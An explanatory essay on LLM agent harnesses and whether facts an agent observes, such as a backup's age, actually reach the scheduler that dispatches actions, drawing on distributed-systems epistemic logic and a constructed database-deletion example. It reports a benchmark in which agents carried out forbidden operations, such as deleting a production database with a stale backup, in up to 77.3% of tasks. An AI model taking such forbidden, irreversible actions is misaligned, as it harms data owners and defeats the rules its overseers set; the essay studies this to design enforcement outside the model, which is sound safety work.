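# Whether facts an LLM agent observes can reach and constrain its control flow

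## How does an LLM agent decide what to do next?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. By itself it cannot open a file, query a database or carry anything over from one call to the next. An LLM agent combines such a model with ordinary software that runs the actions the model proposes and returns the results to it as text. Agents now repair code, operate websites and automate IT operations.

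Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It builds the model's input, runs its tools, stores state and determines when to call the model again. A tool is any function the harness can run for the model, such as a shell command or a database query. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) argues that a model becomes an agent only once the harness supplies what the model lacks, which is at minimum tools to act with and a memory that carries state across calls.

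When the work is split this way, one piece of software can observe a fact while another chooses the action. For example, a tool may return the age of a backup, and the harness may store it correctly. A deletion that should have been stopped because of the backup's age can still go ahead if the component that allows it never reads that value.

### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a single request through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's own machine. The user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness sends the model a list containing the standing instructions, the tool definitions, a description of what the shell tool may access, the current directory and, last, the user's request.

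The model returns two items, a piece of reasoning and a function call. The call is a short structured text that names the shell tool and gives the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The command has not yet run on the user's machine. The harness parses the call, runs the command, appends the output to the list under the same identifier as the call, and sends the whole list again. The list now includes the text of the file, so the model can propose an edit. The cycle may repeat hundreds of times before the model ends the turn by producing a message to the user instead of another call.

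This cycle is the control loop, and the text that the model receives on a given call is its context. Codex sends the complete context on every call and does not rely on the server to store the previous request. Once the harness appends a tool result, the model therefore receives that result on every later call until the harness removes it from the list.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, put the arrangement into a formula. Let *sₜ* be the agent's whole state at step *t*, and let *c* be the function by which the harness turns that state into context. The model then draws its next action *aₜ* from a probability distribution π:

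*aₜ* ~ π( · | *c*(*sₜ*) )

The model receives only *c*(*sₜ*), the text that *c* produces from the state *sₜ*. If two states differ in some fact but *c* produces the same text from both, the model is equally likely to propose a deletion in either. A better model does not help, because the difference is missing from its input.

The formula has one known exception. Servers that run models save computation by keeping intermediate results from earlier text in a KV cache. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an audit of seven families of open-weight models in which cached results from an abandoned branch of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the harness had removed the branch's text from the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the fault mainly in sessions that keep server state across an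 aborted step, so the formula holds for most purposes.

### Control flow in code and control flow from the model

In the README example, the model picked every step, but not every system works this way. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which predefined code paths fix the order of steps, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and choice of tools. People commonly call both agents, and in practice most systems let code fix some steps and the model choose others.

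The best evidence on how LLM agents decide what to do next comes from source code. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the harnesses of 13 open-source coding agents and recorded who or what decides the next step in each. In nine, the model selects the tools and steers the exploration. In two, Agentless and AutoCodeRover, the code fixes the order of phases and calls the model within them. Aider leaves the choice of files to the user, and Prometheus is a hybrid. The sample covers only coding agents and excludes Claude Code, Cursor and other products because their source is closed.

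Even the nine model-driven agents run inside a loop written by a programmer, which ends on a completion signal or when a budget runs out. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same design in Codex CLI, OpenCode and Ark, a small research prototype. Each uses a plain `while` loop in which the model chooses the next tool on each pass. Agentless also combines code and model decisions, although it is a fixed pipeline of ten stages. The model writes candidate patches, and code then picks one by majority vote. In Aider, the harness automatically runs the linter and the tests after each edit and sends any errors back to the model, up to a set number of times.

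Some designers now argue for putting more of the control flow in code. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes running an open-ended job, such as a search for security holes, as a bounded loop. The program controls the step limit and stopping checks, and the model makes the choice at each step. In *CodeMeepo* (2026), a system for porting code repositories, a deterministic state machine selects which agent runs next, and a model's statement that the port is complete cannot replace the stopping rule.

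In Prometheus, the model picks the tools within each stage, but code controls the move from one stage to the next by testing named fields such as `state["reproduced_bug"]`. The program therefore branches on whether the agent has reproduced the bug. In a purely model-driven agent, the same fact would be a line of test output in the context, and it could affect the run only through what the model wrote next.

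The scheduler is the part of the harness that determines which action, model call or sub-agent runs next, if any. Dispatch is the moment when it releases an action for execution. In a loop like Codex's, the scheduler does little more than release what the model has proposed, subject to permission checks. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) likewise describes the model as proposing tool calls and the harness as controlling the loop, validating permissions and executing the calls. The permission checks may use very little information. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has a policy engine that allows a tool call, blocks it or requires the user's confirmation, and Rombaut describes these requirements as set per tool. A per-tool rule treats a deletion the same way regardless of what the agent has just learned about the backup.

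### Where a fact can sit

Shah and Kathrotia divide an agent's state into four stores: the working context, the session history, the persistent memory and the environment. They add a separate fifth store for approvals and audit records, which the agent must not be able to modify. Mraz and colleagues study multi-agent systems, in which an orchestrator (a scheduler that hands out tasks) directs workers. They add the orchestrator's state and each worker's private context, which brings the total across the two accounts to seven.

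| Place | What it holds | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The text of the current model call | The model, on that call | Until the harness shortens, resets or rebuilds it |
| Session history | The full transcript of one run, outside the prompt | The harness; the model only if the harness reloads a passage | Usually the run; a rollback can cut it short |
| Persistent memory | Notes and facts from earlier runs | The harness; the model after retrieval into context | Across runs, until something overwrites or revokes the entry |
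| Log | Calls, results, approvals, times | Operators and auditors; the scheduler only if its code reads the log | As long as the operator keeps it |
| Orchestrator state | The plan, task status, variables in the scheduling code | The orchestrator | The run, or longer if the program saves it |
| A sub-agent's private context | Its task, tool results and reasoning | That sub-agent | Until it finishes, crashes or compacts |
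| Outside environment | Files, databases, web services | Anyone with access, by way of a tool call | Independent of the run, and open to change at any time |

Some of these rows overlap in real products. In the hosted service that Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes, the session is itself an append-only log, and the harness runs separately from the sandbox where code executes. Usually, the harness and files share one container, so if the container stops, the run ends too.

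The model reads directly only from its context, which is among the least durable places to keep a fact. When the list of items in Codex grows past a threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter one in a step called compaction. The new list includes an encrypted item that Bolin calls opaque, so a fact may survive there in a form that the harness's own code cannot test. Other harnesses clear the context outright. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that engineers added context resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it neared its context limit, a reason unrelated to which facts the context held.

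A log, by contrast, lasts, and it is good evidence if the agent cannot write to it freely, but its reader is usually a person who arrives later. Gertler and colleagues describe traces and logs as what makes an agent's behaviour understandable afterwards. They also describe standing instructions, the files of rules that many agents load at the start, as text that the model sees and that nothing enforces unless a check outside the model does. Safety rules, like facts, therefore need to be kept where such a check can use them.

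A fact that a sub-agent observes may never reach the orchestrator. Mraz and colleagues describe a worker that crashes after reasoning through several possible edits but before writing any of them. The repository is unharmed, but no record remains of what the worker had decided. They also observe that most orchestrators track the order of tasks but not what each task read or wrote. Such an orchestrator can record that a backup check finished without recording its result.

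The environment holds the fact itself, and every other place holds at best a copy, which can be wrong from the start. Rombaut found that in one configuration of Agentless, every edit the model requests gets the same reply, that the file has been edited successfully. The harness collects the edits and applies them afterwards, so the model never receives the real state of the file.

### A constructed example: the nine-day-old backup

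The following case is invented, and small enough to follow line by line. A company uses an agent to retire old databases. Its safety rule is that the agent may delete a production database only if the last successful backup is at most 24 hours old. For one production database the backup tool reports an age of 216 hours, which is nine days. The harness contains this code:

```
def check_backup(db):
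    result = call_tool("backup_status", db)
    log.write(db, result.age_hours)       # writes 216
    return result.error is None           # True if the call worked

for db in ask_model(rules, inventory):    # model picks the databases
    if check_backup(db):
        dispatch("delete_database", db)
    else:
        dispatch("alert_operator", db)
```

The control flow is mixed because the model chooses which databases to retire and code fixes what happens to each. The tool call succeeds, the function writes the correct age, 216, to the log and returns `True`, and the loop deletes the database. The model had the safety rule in its input when it chose the databases, but nothing had called the backup tool yet.

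Two questions about this failure are easy to run together. Did the fact reach the component that decides? And did it constrain the decision?

One way to answer these questions is to run the code again with a backup that is two hours old. Only the log entry changes. `check_backup` still returns `True`, and the deletion goes ahead, this time within the rule. The deciding loop receives the same input in both runs, so the backup's age did not reach it and could not have constrained it. Logicians define knowledge formally using comparisons of this kind. The second run also shows how testing could miss the fault, since the program does the right thing whenever the backup is fresh.

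Now suppose a programmer changes `check_backup` to return the whole result and changes the loop to test `result.error`. The loop can then use the number 216 when it selects the next step. The fact has reached the scheduler, but the database is still lost.

Or suppose the harness puts both the rule and the number into the model's context and lets the model decide whether to call `delete_database`. Most of the agents in Rombaut's sample would handle it this way, and a capable model will often decline. But the deletion remains available, because the loop would dispatch the call if the model wrote it. A fact constrains the control flow only when it changes which actions the scheduler can dispatch, and here it has changed only what the model is likely to propose.

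Only measurement can show how far to rely on that likelihood, and *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a task close to the invented case. An agent is asked to delete a retired production database whose latest backup failed and whose last good one is 13 days old, against a limit of six days. The benchmark's tools do not block forbidden operations, so the outcome depends on the agent alone. When all the evidence was available through ordinary tool calls, the ten models carried out a forbidden operation in between 3.0% and 77.3% of the 300 tasks. These figures do not separate agents that never looked up the decisive fact from those that read it and went ahead. The OpenAI and Anthropic models tested were also the fast variants, and larger ones may do better. Still, even the lowest rate was 3.0%, and the owner of a production database wants a rule about deleting it to hold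 every time.

A fact can also constrain the run without reaching the model. For example, a check in the scheduling code could compare 216 with 24 and block the deletion without the model receiving the number. Whether a fact "reached the agent" therefore depends on which component is meant.

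## What is the difference between recording a fact and knowing it?

In the example of the nine-day-old backup, the harness correctly logged the backup's age as 216 hours and then deleted the database. Whether the system knew that the backup was too old depends on what it means for a machine to know something. Two natural definitions, that knowledge is stored information and that it is whatever guides action, both give the wrong answer for some very simple devices.

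### Information that nothing uses

Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, asks what happens physically when knowledge builds up in one part of a closed system. One candidate he considers is mutual information, which measures how far the state of one thing narrows down the state of another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*X*, *Y*)

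Here *H*, the entropy, is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a state. If a backup's age in whole hours is equally likely to be any of 256 values, identifying it takes eight questions. Someone who reads an accurate log entry of the age doesn't need to ask any of them, so the log and the age share eight bits of information.

Flint imagines a computer that scans a shipping container with a camera, finds an object and stores its position. Over many trials in which the object's position varies, the computer's memory shares information with that position. But the light that reaches the camera also makes microscopic changes to the surface of the computer's case. The case therefore shares information with the position too, but nobody would say that it knows where the object is.

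The traces on the case may be too faint to count as knowledge, but *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) gives an example with a detailed record. A go-kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall, then corrects its course and carries on, while an internal hard drive records all its sensor data. With this recording, the kart shares even more information with the track than a kart that plans its turns, but the recording never affects the steering.

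The log in the backup example is like that hard drive. It holds eight bits about the backup's age, but the `True` that reaches the deciding loop carries none. Mutual information can distinguish the log from the loop if we measure it at the loop. If we measure it over the whole harness, we get eight bits and miss the fault.

### Knowledge that nobody acts on

The opposite idea is that knowledge is whatever produces effective action. Flint's test for knowledge in this sense moves an agent to a different environment at a certain moment and compares its performance there with how it would have performed had it been there from the start. The more the move hurts its performance, the more the agent had learned about its original environment.

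A go-kart that has planned for a right turn does badly if the track suddenly bends left. The kart that steers by bumping into walls does the same thing with or without the hard drive. By this test, recording the data doesn't count as knowing it, which seems right. The backup code also fails the test, because it deletes the database no matter how old the backup is.

Flint's counterexample is a ship that charts a coastline and sinks before anyone uses the map. No action depended on the map, so by this test no knowledge built up. Yet anyone aboard would have seen an accurate map taking shape, and Flint finds it strange to deny that the map was knowledge. Charlie Steiner suggests in a comment on the post that we count the map as knowledge because we expect someone to be able to read it.

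Steiner's suggestion fits the log well. An auditor who opens the log the next morning will learn that the backup was nine days old, but the deletion loop has no code that opens it. Asking whether the harness "contains knowledge" obscures this difference, so an account that is useful for engineering has to name the component that needs the knowledge.

### Knowledge as a property of a component's state

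Computer scientists who study distributed systems, in which several machines or processes work together by exchanging messages, have had such an account for decades. The standard textbook is *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995). *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) gives a compact version with only a few definitions.

A global state describes everything at one instant. It consists of a local state for each component and an environment state, which covers whatever the local states leave out. A component's local state is the information it may use to choose its next action. A run *r* is one complete history, assigning a global state to each time *t*, and *rᵢ*(*t*) is the local state of component *i* at that time. A system *R* is the set of all possible runs, and a point (*r*, *t*) is run *r* at time *t*.

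Two points are indistinguishable to component *i* if its local state is the same at both. The component knows a fact φ, written *Kᵢ*φ, when φ holds at every point it cannot distinguish from the current one:

*Kᵢ*φ is true at (*r*, *t*) if and only if φ is true at every point (*r*′, *t*′) of *R* with *r*′*ᵢ*(*t*′) = *rᵢ*(*t*)

It follows that a component can know only what is true, because the current point is among those the definition checks.

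We can apply the definition to the two runs of the backup code compared earlier, with φ as "the last successful backup is more than 24 hours old". The log writer is the code inside `check_backup` at the moment it writes the entry. The scheduler is the loop that dispatches the deletion.

| | Old backup | Fresh backup |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the backup | 216 hours | 2 hours |
| Log writer's local state | database name, 216 | database name, 2 |
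| Scheduler's local state | database name, `True` | database name, `True` |
| Is φ true? | Yes | No |

If the backup tool is always accurate, the backup is old at every point where the log writer holds 216, so the log writer knows φ. The scheduler's state is the same in both columns, but φ is true in only one, so the scheduler does not know whether φ is true. If the backup tool sometimes reports a wrong age, the log writer knows only that the tool reported 216.

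The designer ascribes this knowledge from outside, by looking at what could have happened, so the definition doesn't attribute a mind to the code. Moses applies it to a lamp switch. When the switch is off, it "knows" that the lamp is dark. When the switch is on, it can "know" that the lamp is lit only if the system contains no run in which the bulb has burnt out.

The same local state can carry different knowledge in different systems, because what could have happened depends on the rest of the program. Moses illustrates this with a line of computers that each hold a number. The computer at one end has to print the largest. It holds 75 and receives a message that its neighbour's number is 100. If every computer, starting from the far end, passes along the larger of its own number and the one it received, the first computer then knows that 100 is the largest. Under other arrangements, a computer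 further down the line might hold 150, so the first computer can't know this from the same message.

In the backup code, a programmer could let the scheduler know that the backup is fresh without passing it the backup's age. If `check_backup` returned `True` only when the backup was at most 24 hours old, the scheduler would receive the same word as before, but its state would now differ according to whether the backup was fresh. A fact reaches the scheduler when the scheduler's state depends in this way on whether the fact holds.

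The analyst has to decide what belongs in a local state. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) compares two choices. A processor never forgets if its local state includes everything it has observed, but it can lose knowledge if the local state includes only its current state. The second choice is the realistic one for an LLM agent, because the model's local state is its context. Once compaction drops a line from the context, the model no longer knows what only that line contained. Counting the full session history as the model's state would mean saying the model knows facts it can no longer read.

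The scheduler has permission to open the log file, but its code never does, so nothing in the file is available to it when it makes a decision. Counting the log as part of the scheduler's state because of that permission is a similar mistake.

### What "the system knows" usually means

Knowledge can also be split among several components so that none of them has it. Suppose the company limits backup age to 24 hours for some databases and 30 days for others. The model has the 24-hour rule for this database in its context but has not received the backup's age. The log writer has the age, 216 hours, but not the rule, and that age would be acceptable under the 30-day limit. Neither component knows that deleting the database is forbidden, although the rule and the age together imply it.

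Halpern and Moses call this distributed knowledge. A group *G* has distributed knowledge of φ if φ holds at every point that no member of the group can tell apart from the current one:

*D*_G φ is true at (*r*, *t*) if and only if φ is true at every point (*r*′, *t*′) of *R* with *r*′*ᵢ*(*t*′) = *rᵢ*(*t*) for all *i* in *G*

Distributed knowledge is what a single component would know if its local state combined the local states of the whole group. It is the weakest kind of group knowledge in Halpern and Moses's hierarchy. It is a stronger condition for some member to know the fact, and stronger still for every member to know it.

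After an accident, people often say that "the system knew", but frequently they have established only distributed knowledge. They have the log, the rules and the transcripts together, whereas no component had all three at the time.

Distributed knowledge becomes the knowledge of a particular component only through a further process, which Halpern and Moses call fact discovery. Their example is deadlock, where processes wait for each other in a circle. Each process may have information only about its own wait, and a detection algorithm finds the circle by gathering the waits in one place. For the database, the equivalent step is to bring the age and the limit together in one component before dispatch.

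A shared memory does not always remove the need for this work. Halpern and Moses show that when processors share a memory and their knowledge is based on its contents, each member knows everything the group knows jointly. But that result assumes that the shared contents are part of every processor's local state. A log that every component can open but only one reads does not meet this condition.

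### Knowledge as the ability to choose accordingly

The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant defines knowledge in terms of choice. A policy assigns an action to each possible environment, and *P* is the set of policies that an agent could carry out. A fact divides the environments into two groups, such as those with a fresh backup and those with an old one. The agent knows the fact if, for any two policies in *P*, it could also follow the first in one group and the second in the other. In mathematical terms, *P* is closed under "if" statements that depend on the fact.

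With two environments (fresh, old) and two actions (delete, alert), there are four policies. A scheduler that receives `True` either way can implement only "always delete" and "always alert". The company wants it to delete if the backup is fresh and alert if the backup is old. That policy combines the other two but lies outside *P*, so the scheduler does not know the backup's condition. Once the scheduler receives the age, it can implement all four policies. In a comment on Flint's post, John Wentworth similarly describes a lack of information as a constraint, like a budget, that forces an agent to act the same way in two worlds it cannot tell apart.

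Garrabrant says he is unsure what "could" means here. The question is easier for software than for people. We can take *P* to contain every policy that some program could carry out in the component's place, with the same inputs, permissions and time limit.

In the backup example this gives the same results as *Kᵢ*. The definitions differ when a component has no choice to make. Suppose the scheduler sends the database's name and the figure 216 to a worker process whose only possible action is to delete what it receives. The worker's local state shows that the backup is old, so the worker knows it on the information-based definition. On Garrabrant's definition the worker has a single policy, and a set with one policy is trivially closed under every "if". The worker therefore counts as knowing the backup's age, and would even if the scheduler had sent only the name. Garrabrant finds this result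 strange. Also requiring that some available policy treat the different cases differently avoids it, but then the worker does not know the age even with 216 in its input.

Moses and Garrabrant also disagree about whether an agent knows its own action. On Moses's account, a component whose local state determines whether it acts always knows what it is doing. Garrabrant's definition rules this out for any agent with a real choice, because no agent could follow the policy "delete if I am not deleting, and otherwise alert".

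In describing an agent system, it seems clearer to use "know" only in the information-based sense and to ask separately what a component can do with what it knows. Otherwise we would call the worker that receives 216 and deletes the database ignorant, and it would be harder to see the actual fault, which is that the worker had no way to refuse. Moses also proves a formal link between what a component knows and what it may do without breaking a rule.

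### Knowing more than one can work out

The main objection to the information-based definition is that a component would know everything its local state implies, however hard the implication is to find. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. A program that stores the product of two enormous primes would know the primes, because they are the same at every point where it stores that number, even if no computer could find them in a reasonable time. Halpern and Pucella point out in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that this makes the definition a poor fit for computer security, which often relies on an attacker's inability to factor such numbers.

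Defenders of the definition accept the point and limit their claims for the definition. In *Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern, Moses and Vardi describe the standard notion as knowledge the system designer ascribes to agents, without assuming that the agents compute it. They and others call this implicit knowledge, written *Kᵢ*φ, and add a second notion, explicit knowledge, written *Xᵢ*φ, for what an agent can work out.

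On one definition, an agent explicitly knows φ when its algorithm for answering questions about φ returns "Yes", rather than "No" or "?". The algorithm is sound if it returns "Yes" only when the agent implicitly knows φ, and "No" only when the agent does not. Halpern and Pucella apply this to an eavesdropper who can take messages apart and decrypt them with keys he has, but cannot break the encryption. He may therefore hold a message without explicitly knowing that he has it. Similarly, a harness that stores an encrypted summary of earlier work, as Codex does after compaction, may hold facts that it cannot read.

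Another approach defines explicit knowledge of φ as implicit knowledge of φ together with awareness of φ. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) gives a recent version of this logic, in which an agent never explicitly knows that it is unaware of φ. Similarly, a scheduler with no variable for the backup's age cannot raise an alarm when the age is missing, because nothing in its code refers to it.

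The distinction matters for language models. Suppose the line giving the backup's age is in the middle of several hundred pages of tool output, all of it in the model's context. The line is then part of the model's local state, so by the first definition the model knows that the backup is old. The definition doesn't cover whether the model will take the line into account when it writes the next tool call, which is an empirical question.

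One could use the model itself as the knowledge algorithm by asking it, just before dispatch, whether the backup is more than 24 hours old. This would often help, but a language model is not a sound algorithm, because it can answer "Yes" or "No" wrongly and its answer may change with the wording of the question. In an ordinary run, nobody asks, so the model has to pick out the relevant line while working on something else. A correct answer to a direct question is weak evidence that it would notice the line without being asked.

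The code comparison `result.age_hours > 24` is a knowledge algorithm for this one fact. It is sound as long as the number is right, and it takes very little computation. Halpern and Moses mention a still stricter reading, on which a processor knows a fact only if the fact appears explicitly in a designated part of its storage. That reading suits a safety rule well, because a programmer can check whether a named field exists and whether the scheduler tests it. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* similarly treats implicit knowledge as useful for specifications and algorithmic knowledge as capturing what agents can compute and use.

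### Two applications to agent systems

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) applies these ideas directly to LLM agents by deriving *Kᵢ* from a system's wiring diagram. An agent's observation consists of the values on its incoming connections, after any filters, and the agent knows whatever holds in every global state that would produce the same observation. A central hub that receives all the workers' outputs knows whatever follows from those outputs together, while each worker knows only its own results unless the hub sends something back. If the worker that checks backups outputs only "check complete", the hub learns nothing about the backups' age.

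Banu uses the framework to predict how errors spread. In his worked example, three workers each make an error 10% of the time, and their merged output is faulty 27.1% of the time. A reviewer who sees all three outputs and catches half of the errors lowers that to about 14.3%. As evidence, he cites a published benchmark in which independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centrally coordinated ones by 4.4. This order matches his prediction, but many other theories would predict it too, and Banu warns against reading the figures as estimates of the quantities in his formulas. His operator also captures only implicit knowledge, since a wiring diagram shows that a value reaches a model, but the value may not affect the model's output.

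In *Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, He and Yu (2026) distinguish "data visibility", where agents can see the recorded observations, from "knowledge visibility", where agents share compatible beliefs, references to the evidence and limits on what they may do. They split each agent's state into a log of evidence, identical for all agents, and a graph that links each belief to the evidence or earlier beliefs behind it.

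In He and Yu's example, a network fault leads an agent to believe that a database has crashed, so the agent shuts down the database's container. Someone restores the container, but the belief remains in the agent's memory, and the agent shuts it down again. They propose removing the false belief, along with any others that rest on it alone, before the agent resumes work. A false belief is not knowledge in the sense of *Kᵢ*, so their "knowledge visibility" is about shared belief. They tested a prototype only in a preliminary simulation, with five agents managing 100 simulated services, and they state that the results are not experimental validation.

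## What must a scheduler know, and be able to stop, for a safety rule to hold?

Most safety rules do not mention knowledge. The rule in the backup example limits deletions by the age of the last backup, regardless of what any program has read. Moses proves that if a condition is necessary for an action, then knowing that the condition holds is also necessary. By this principle, which he calls Knowledge of Preconditions, such a rule still determines what the program must know when it acts.

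Moses gives the example of a bank whose cash machines may pay out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has enough money, but the machine cannot reach the bank's computers, so it does not pay her. Although the rule concerns only her balance, a disconnected machine cannot distinguish Alice from a customer with an empty account. If it paid her, it would also pay that customer, so it has to refuse both to keep the rule in every case.

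### The proof

The proof uses the definition of knowledge from the previous section, where component *i* knows ψ when ψ is true at every point where *i* has the same local state. A condition ψ is necessary for an action α in a system *R* if ψ is true at every point of *R* where *i* performs α.

The theorem needs one assumption, that α is what Moses calls a conscious action. This means only that *i*'s local state determines whether *i* performs α. A deterministic program that can move at every time step meets the assumption for all its actions.

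Moses proves the principle by supposing that it fails:

1. Suppose that *i* performs α at some point (*r*, *t*) without knowing ψ.
2. By the definition of knowledge, there is another point (*r*′, *t*′) where *i* has the same local state and ψ is false.
3. Because the local state determines whether *i* performs α, *i* performs α at (*r*′, *t*′) as well.
4. There is therefore a point where *i* performs α and ψ is false, so ψ is not a necessary condition for α.

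The argument does not depend on how the components communicate, or on whether the programmer thought in terms of knowledge. It does not cover asynchronous systems, in which a component may wait any length of time for its turn, though Moses notes that variants of the theorem do. For a single scheduler, we can avoid this restriction by counting time in the scheduler's own steps.

In the backup code, α is the dispatch of `delete_database` and ψ is "the last successful backup is at most 24 hours old". The points (*r*, *t*) and (*r*′, *t*′) in the proof come from the two runs compared earlier, one with a fresh backup and one with an old backup. If the database is called `orders`, the scheduler holds `orders` and `True` in both runs, so it deletes the database in both, which breaks the rule in the run with the old backup.

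The fault is therefore present even in the run with the fresh backup, where nothing goes wrong. A reviewer can find it before any backup goes stale by taking a correct deletion and checking whether the scheduler could have received the same input if the backup had been old.

A programmer could fix the code by passing the scheduler the age and comparing it with 24, or by refusing every deletion. A programmer could also make the bad run impossible, for example by having the harness take a new backup and wait for it to succeed before the loop starts. The scheduler would then know that the backup is fresh, even though its own code and inputs haven't changed. It would lose that knowledge if someone later removed the backup step, which might be in a different file.

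Moses observes that the designer must give the component the information and make sure the component detects that it has this information. The earlier repair passed the age to a loop that tested only for an error, so the loop did not detect that it had the age.

Keeping the rule has a drawback, as it did for Alice. If the backup tool is down, the scheduler has to leave every database alone, including those with fresh backups.

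### When no alarm has sounded

Many systems instead let actions go ahead unless a monitor raises an alarm. Suppose a monitor checks all backups once an hour and sends the scheduler a warning about any that are more than 24 hours old. The scheduler deletes a database unless it has received a warning about that database's backup.

By Moses's principle, the scheduler must know that the backup is fresh, and its only evidence is the absence of a warning. That is enough only if the warning has already arrived in every run where the backup is stale at dispatch. Many ordinary faults can delay or prevent the warning. The monitor may have crashed on Tuesday, the warning may still be in a queue, or someone may have added `orders` to the inventory but not to the monitor's list. Even with everything working, the backup may have passed the limit twenty minutes ago, with the next check forty minutes away.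 In each case, the scheduler's local state is the same as it would be with a fresh backup.

A computer can learn something from not receiving a message if it knows when the message would have arrived. Moses returns to his line of four computers, in which the first has to print the largest number held by any of them. All four start together, and every message takes one clock cycle to arrive. Each computer passes a number towards the first only if that number is larger than any it has already sent. At time 1 the first computer receives the number 100. It cannot print 100 yet, because a larger number may still be on its way from further down the line. If nothing more has arrived by time 3, it knows that 100 is the largest, because any larger number would have reached it by then.

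This works because the first computer has a clock, the delivery time is fixed and the length of the line is known. If messages could get lost, silence at time 3 would not rule out a larger number, so the first computer would not know the answer.

For the backup monitor, the corresponding guarantee is that a warning always reaches the scheduler before dispatch when the backup is stale. This is hard to guarantee if the monitor can crash or the network can fail. It is easier to have the monitor send a dated confirmation when the backup is fresh, and to let the scheduler delete only when it holds one. The confirmation still has to be true and remain true until dispatch, but a crashed monitor or a lost message now blocks the deletion.

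A language model that reads its context has the same problem. If the context mentions no trouble with the backup, the model can't tell from the context alone whether the backup is fine, nobody checked it, or compaction removed the warning.

### When the model makes the request

In a loop like Codex's, the scheduler mostly releases what the model proposes. A good model's judgement might make up for what the scheduler doesn't know, for example by not proposing to delete a database with a stale backup.

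We can treat the model and the scheduler as separate components. The model's local state is its context, and its action is writing a request. Because the harness samples the model's output, the same context can produce a deletion request on one call and not on the next. The request is therefore not a conscious action in Moses's sense, so the theorem does not apply to it.

It does apply to the scheduler. The scheduler's code reads the request, so the request is part of its local state, and whether it dispatches the deletion depends only on that state. So if the safety rule holds, the scheduler must know the backup is fresh whenever it dispatches a deletion.

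Suppose the scheduler has only the request to delete `orders`. It then knows that the backup is fresh only if the model never makes this request when the backup is stale. If the model does so in even one possible run, the scheduler doesn't know that the backup is fresh in any run with this request, including the many in which the model is right, because its local state is the same in all of them.

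So the theorem gives no assurance beyond the model's reliability. Every model tested in EpiSEM-Bench carried out some forbidden operations, so a request from one of those models does not convey that the operation is allowed. A statement from the model that it has checked the backup has the same problem, because it conveys that the backup is fresh only if the model never makes that statement falsely.

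Turning sampling off wouldn't make the rule hold. The context would then determine the request, so the theorem would apply to the model too, but a deterministic model can request the same forbidden deletion every time. The scheduler can know that the backup is fresh, however the model behaves, if it receives the backup's age from the tool and its own code tests the number. The model's request then affects only whether a deletion comes up for dispatch.

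### Rules that hold with high probability

A company may accept a rule that holds in 99.9% of deletions. For such requirements, *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) replaces knowledge with a degree of belief. A component's degree of belief in φ is the probability that φ is true given its local state, calculated over all runs of the system. As with *Kᵢ*, an analyst ascribes this belief from outside. It is not the confidence a language model reports when asked.

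Their main theorem, writing *βᵢ*(φ) for *i*'s degree of belief in φ, is:

Pr(φ is true when *i* performs α) = the average of *βᵢ*(φ) at the moments when *i* performs α

Both sides cover only the runs in which *i* performs α. The proof is essentially the law of total probability. It groups those runs by the local state in which *i* acts, multiplies the probability of each state by the belief *i* holds in that state, and adds the products.

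Suppose that in 95% of its deletions the scheduler has received a report of a fresh backup, and that 99.9% of those reports are right. In the other 5% the backup tool timed out and the code went ahead anyway, and 80% of those backups happened to be fresh. The rule then holds in

0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.80 ≈ 0.989

of all deletions, or 98.9%. If the scheduler refuses to delete after a timeout, the figure rises to 99.9%, and violations fall from about eleven per thousand deletions to one. The company gives up 5% of its deletions for this, most of which would have been harmless.

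The theorem assumes that the component performs the action at most once in a run, which a designer can ensure by numbering repeated deletions as separate actions. It also assumes that, given the local state, whether φ is true is independent of whether the component acts. Zamir and Moses show that this independence holds if the action is deterministic, or if events up to the moment of action determine whether φ is true. Such events determine a backup's age, so the theorem covers a sampled model, unlike Moses's original principle.

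Here the model is the component and its context is the local state. If 90% of backups are fresh and the contexts contain no information about how old the backups are, 90% of the model's deletion requests will comply with the rule, however capable the model is.

The theorem also requires a probability for every chance event in the system, but an attacker's choice of when to disable the backups has no such probability. Zamir and Moses handle such choices by fixing them in advance and analysing each case separately.

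A good average can hide some very bad decisions. In an example from the paper, Alice and Bob have to fire at the same time, and when Alice fires, Bob must fire too with a probability of at least 0.95. Alice sends Bob two messages, each of which gets lost with probability 0.1, and then fires whatever happens. Bob fires if he receives at least one of them, so they succeed with probability 0.99, well above the target. Before they fire, Bob replies to say whether he received anything. In 0.9% of the runs in which Alice fires, both her messages get lost, Bob's "No" reaches her, and she fires although she is certain that he won't. If she held back after a "No", the probability that Bob fires when she does would rise to 0.99899. For an action as hard to undo as deleting a database, it seems wise to examine every local state in which the scheduler acts, not only the average.

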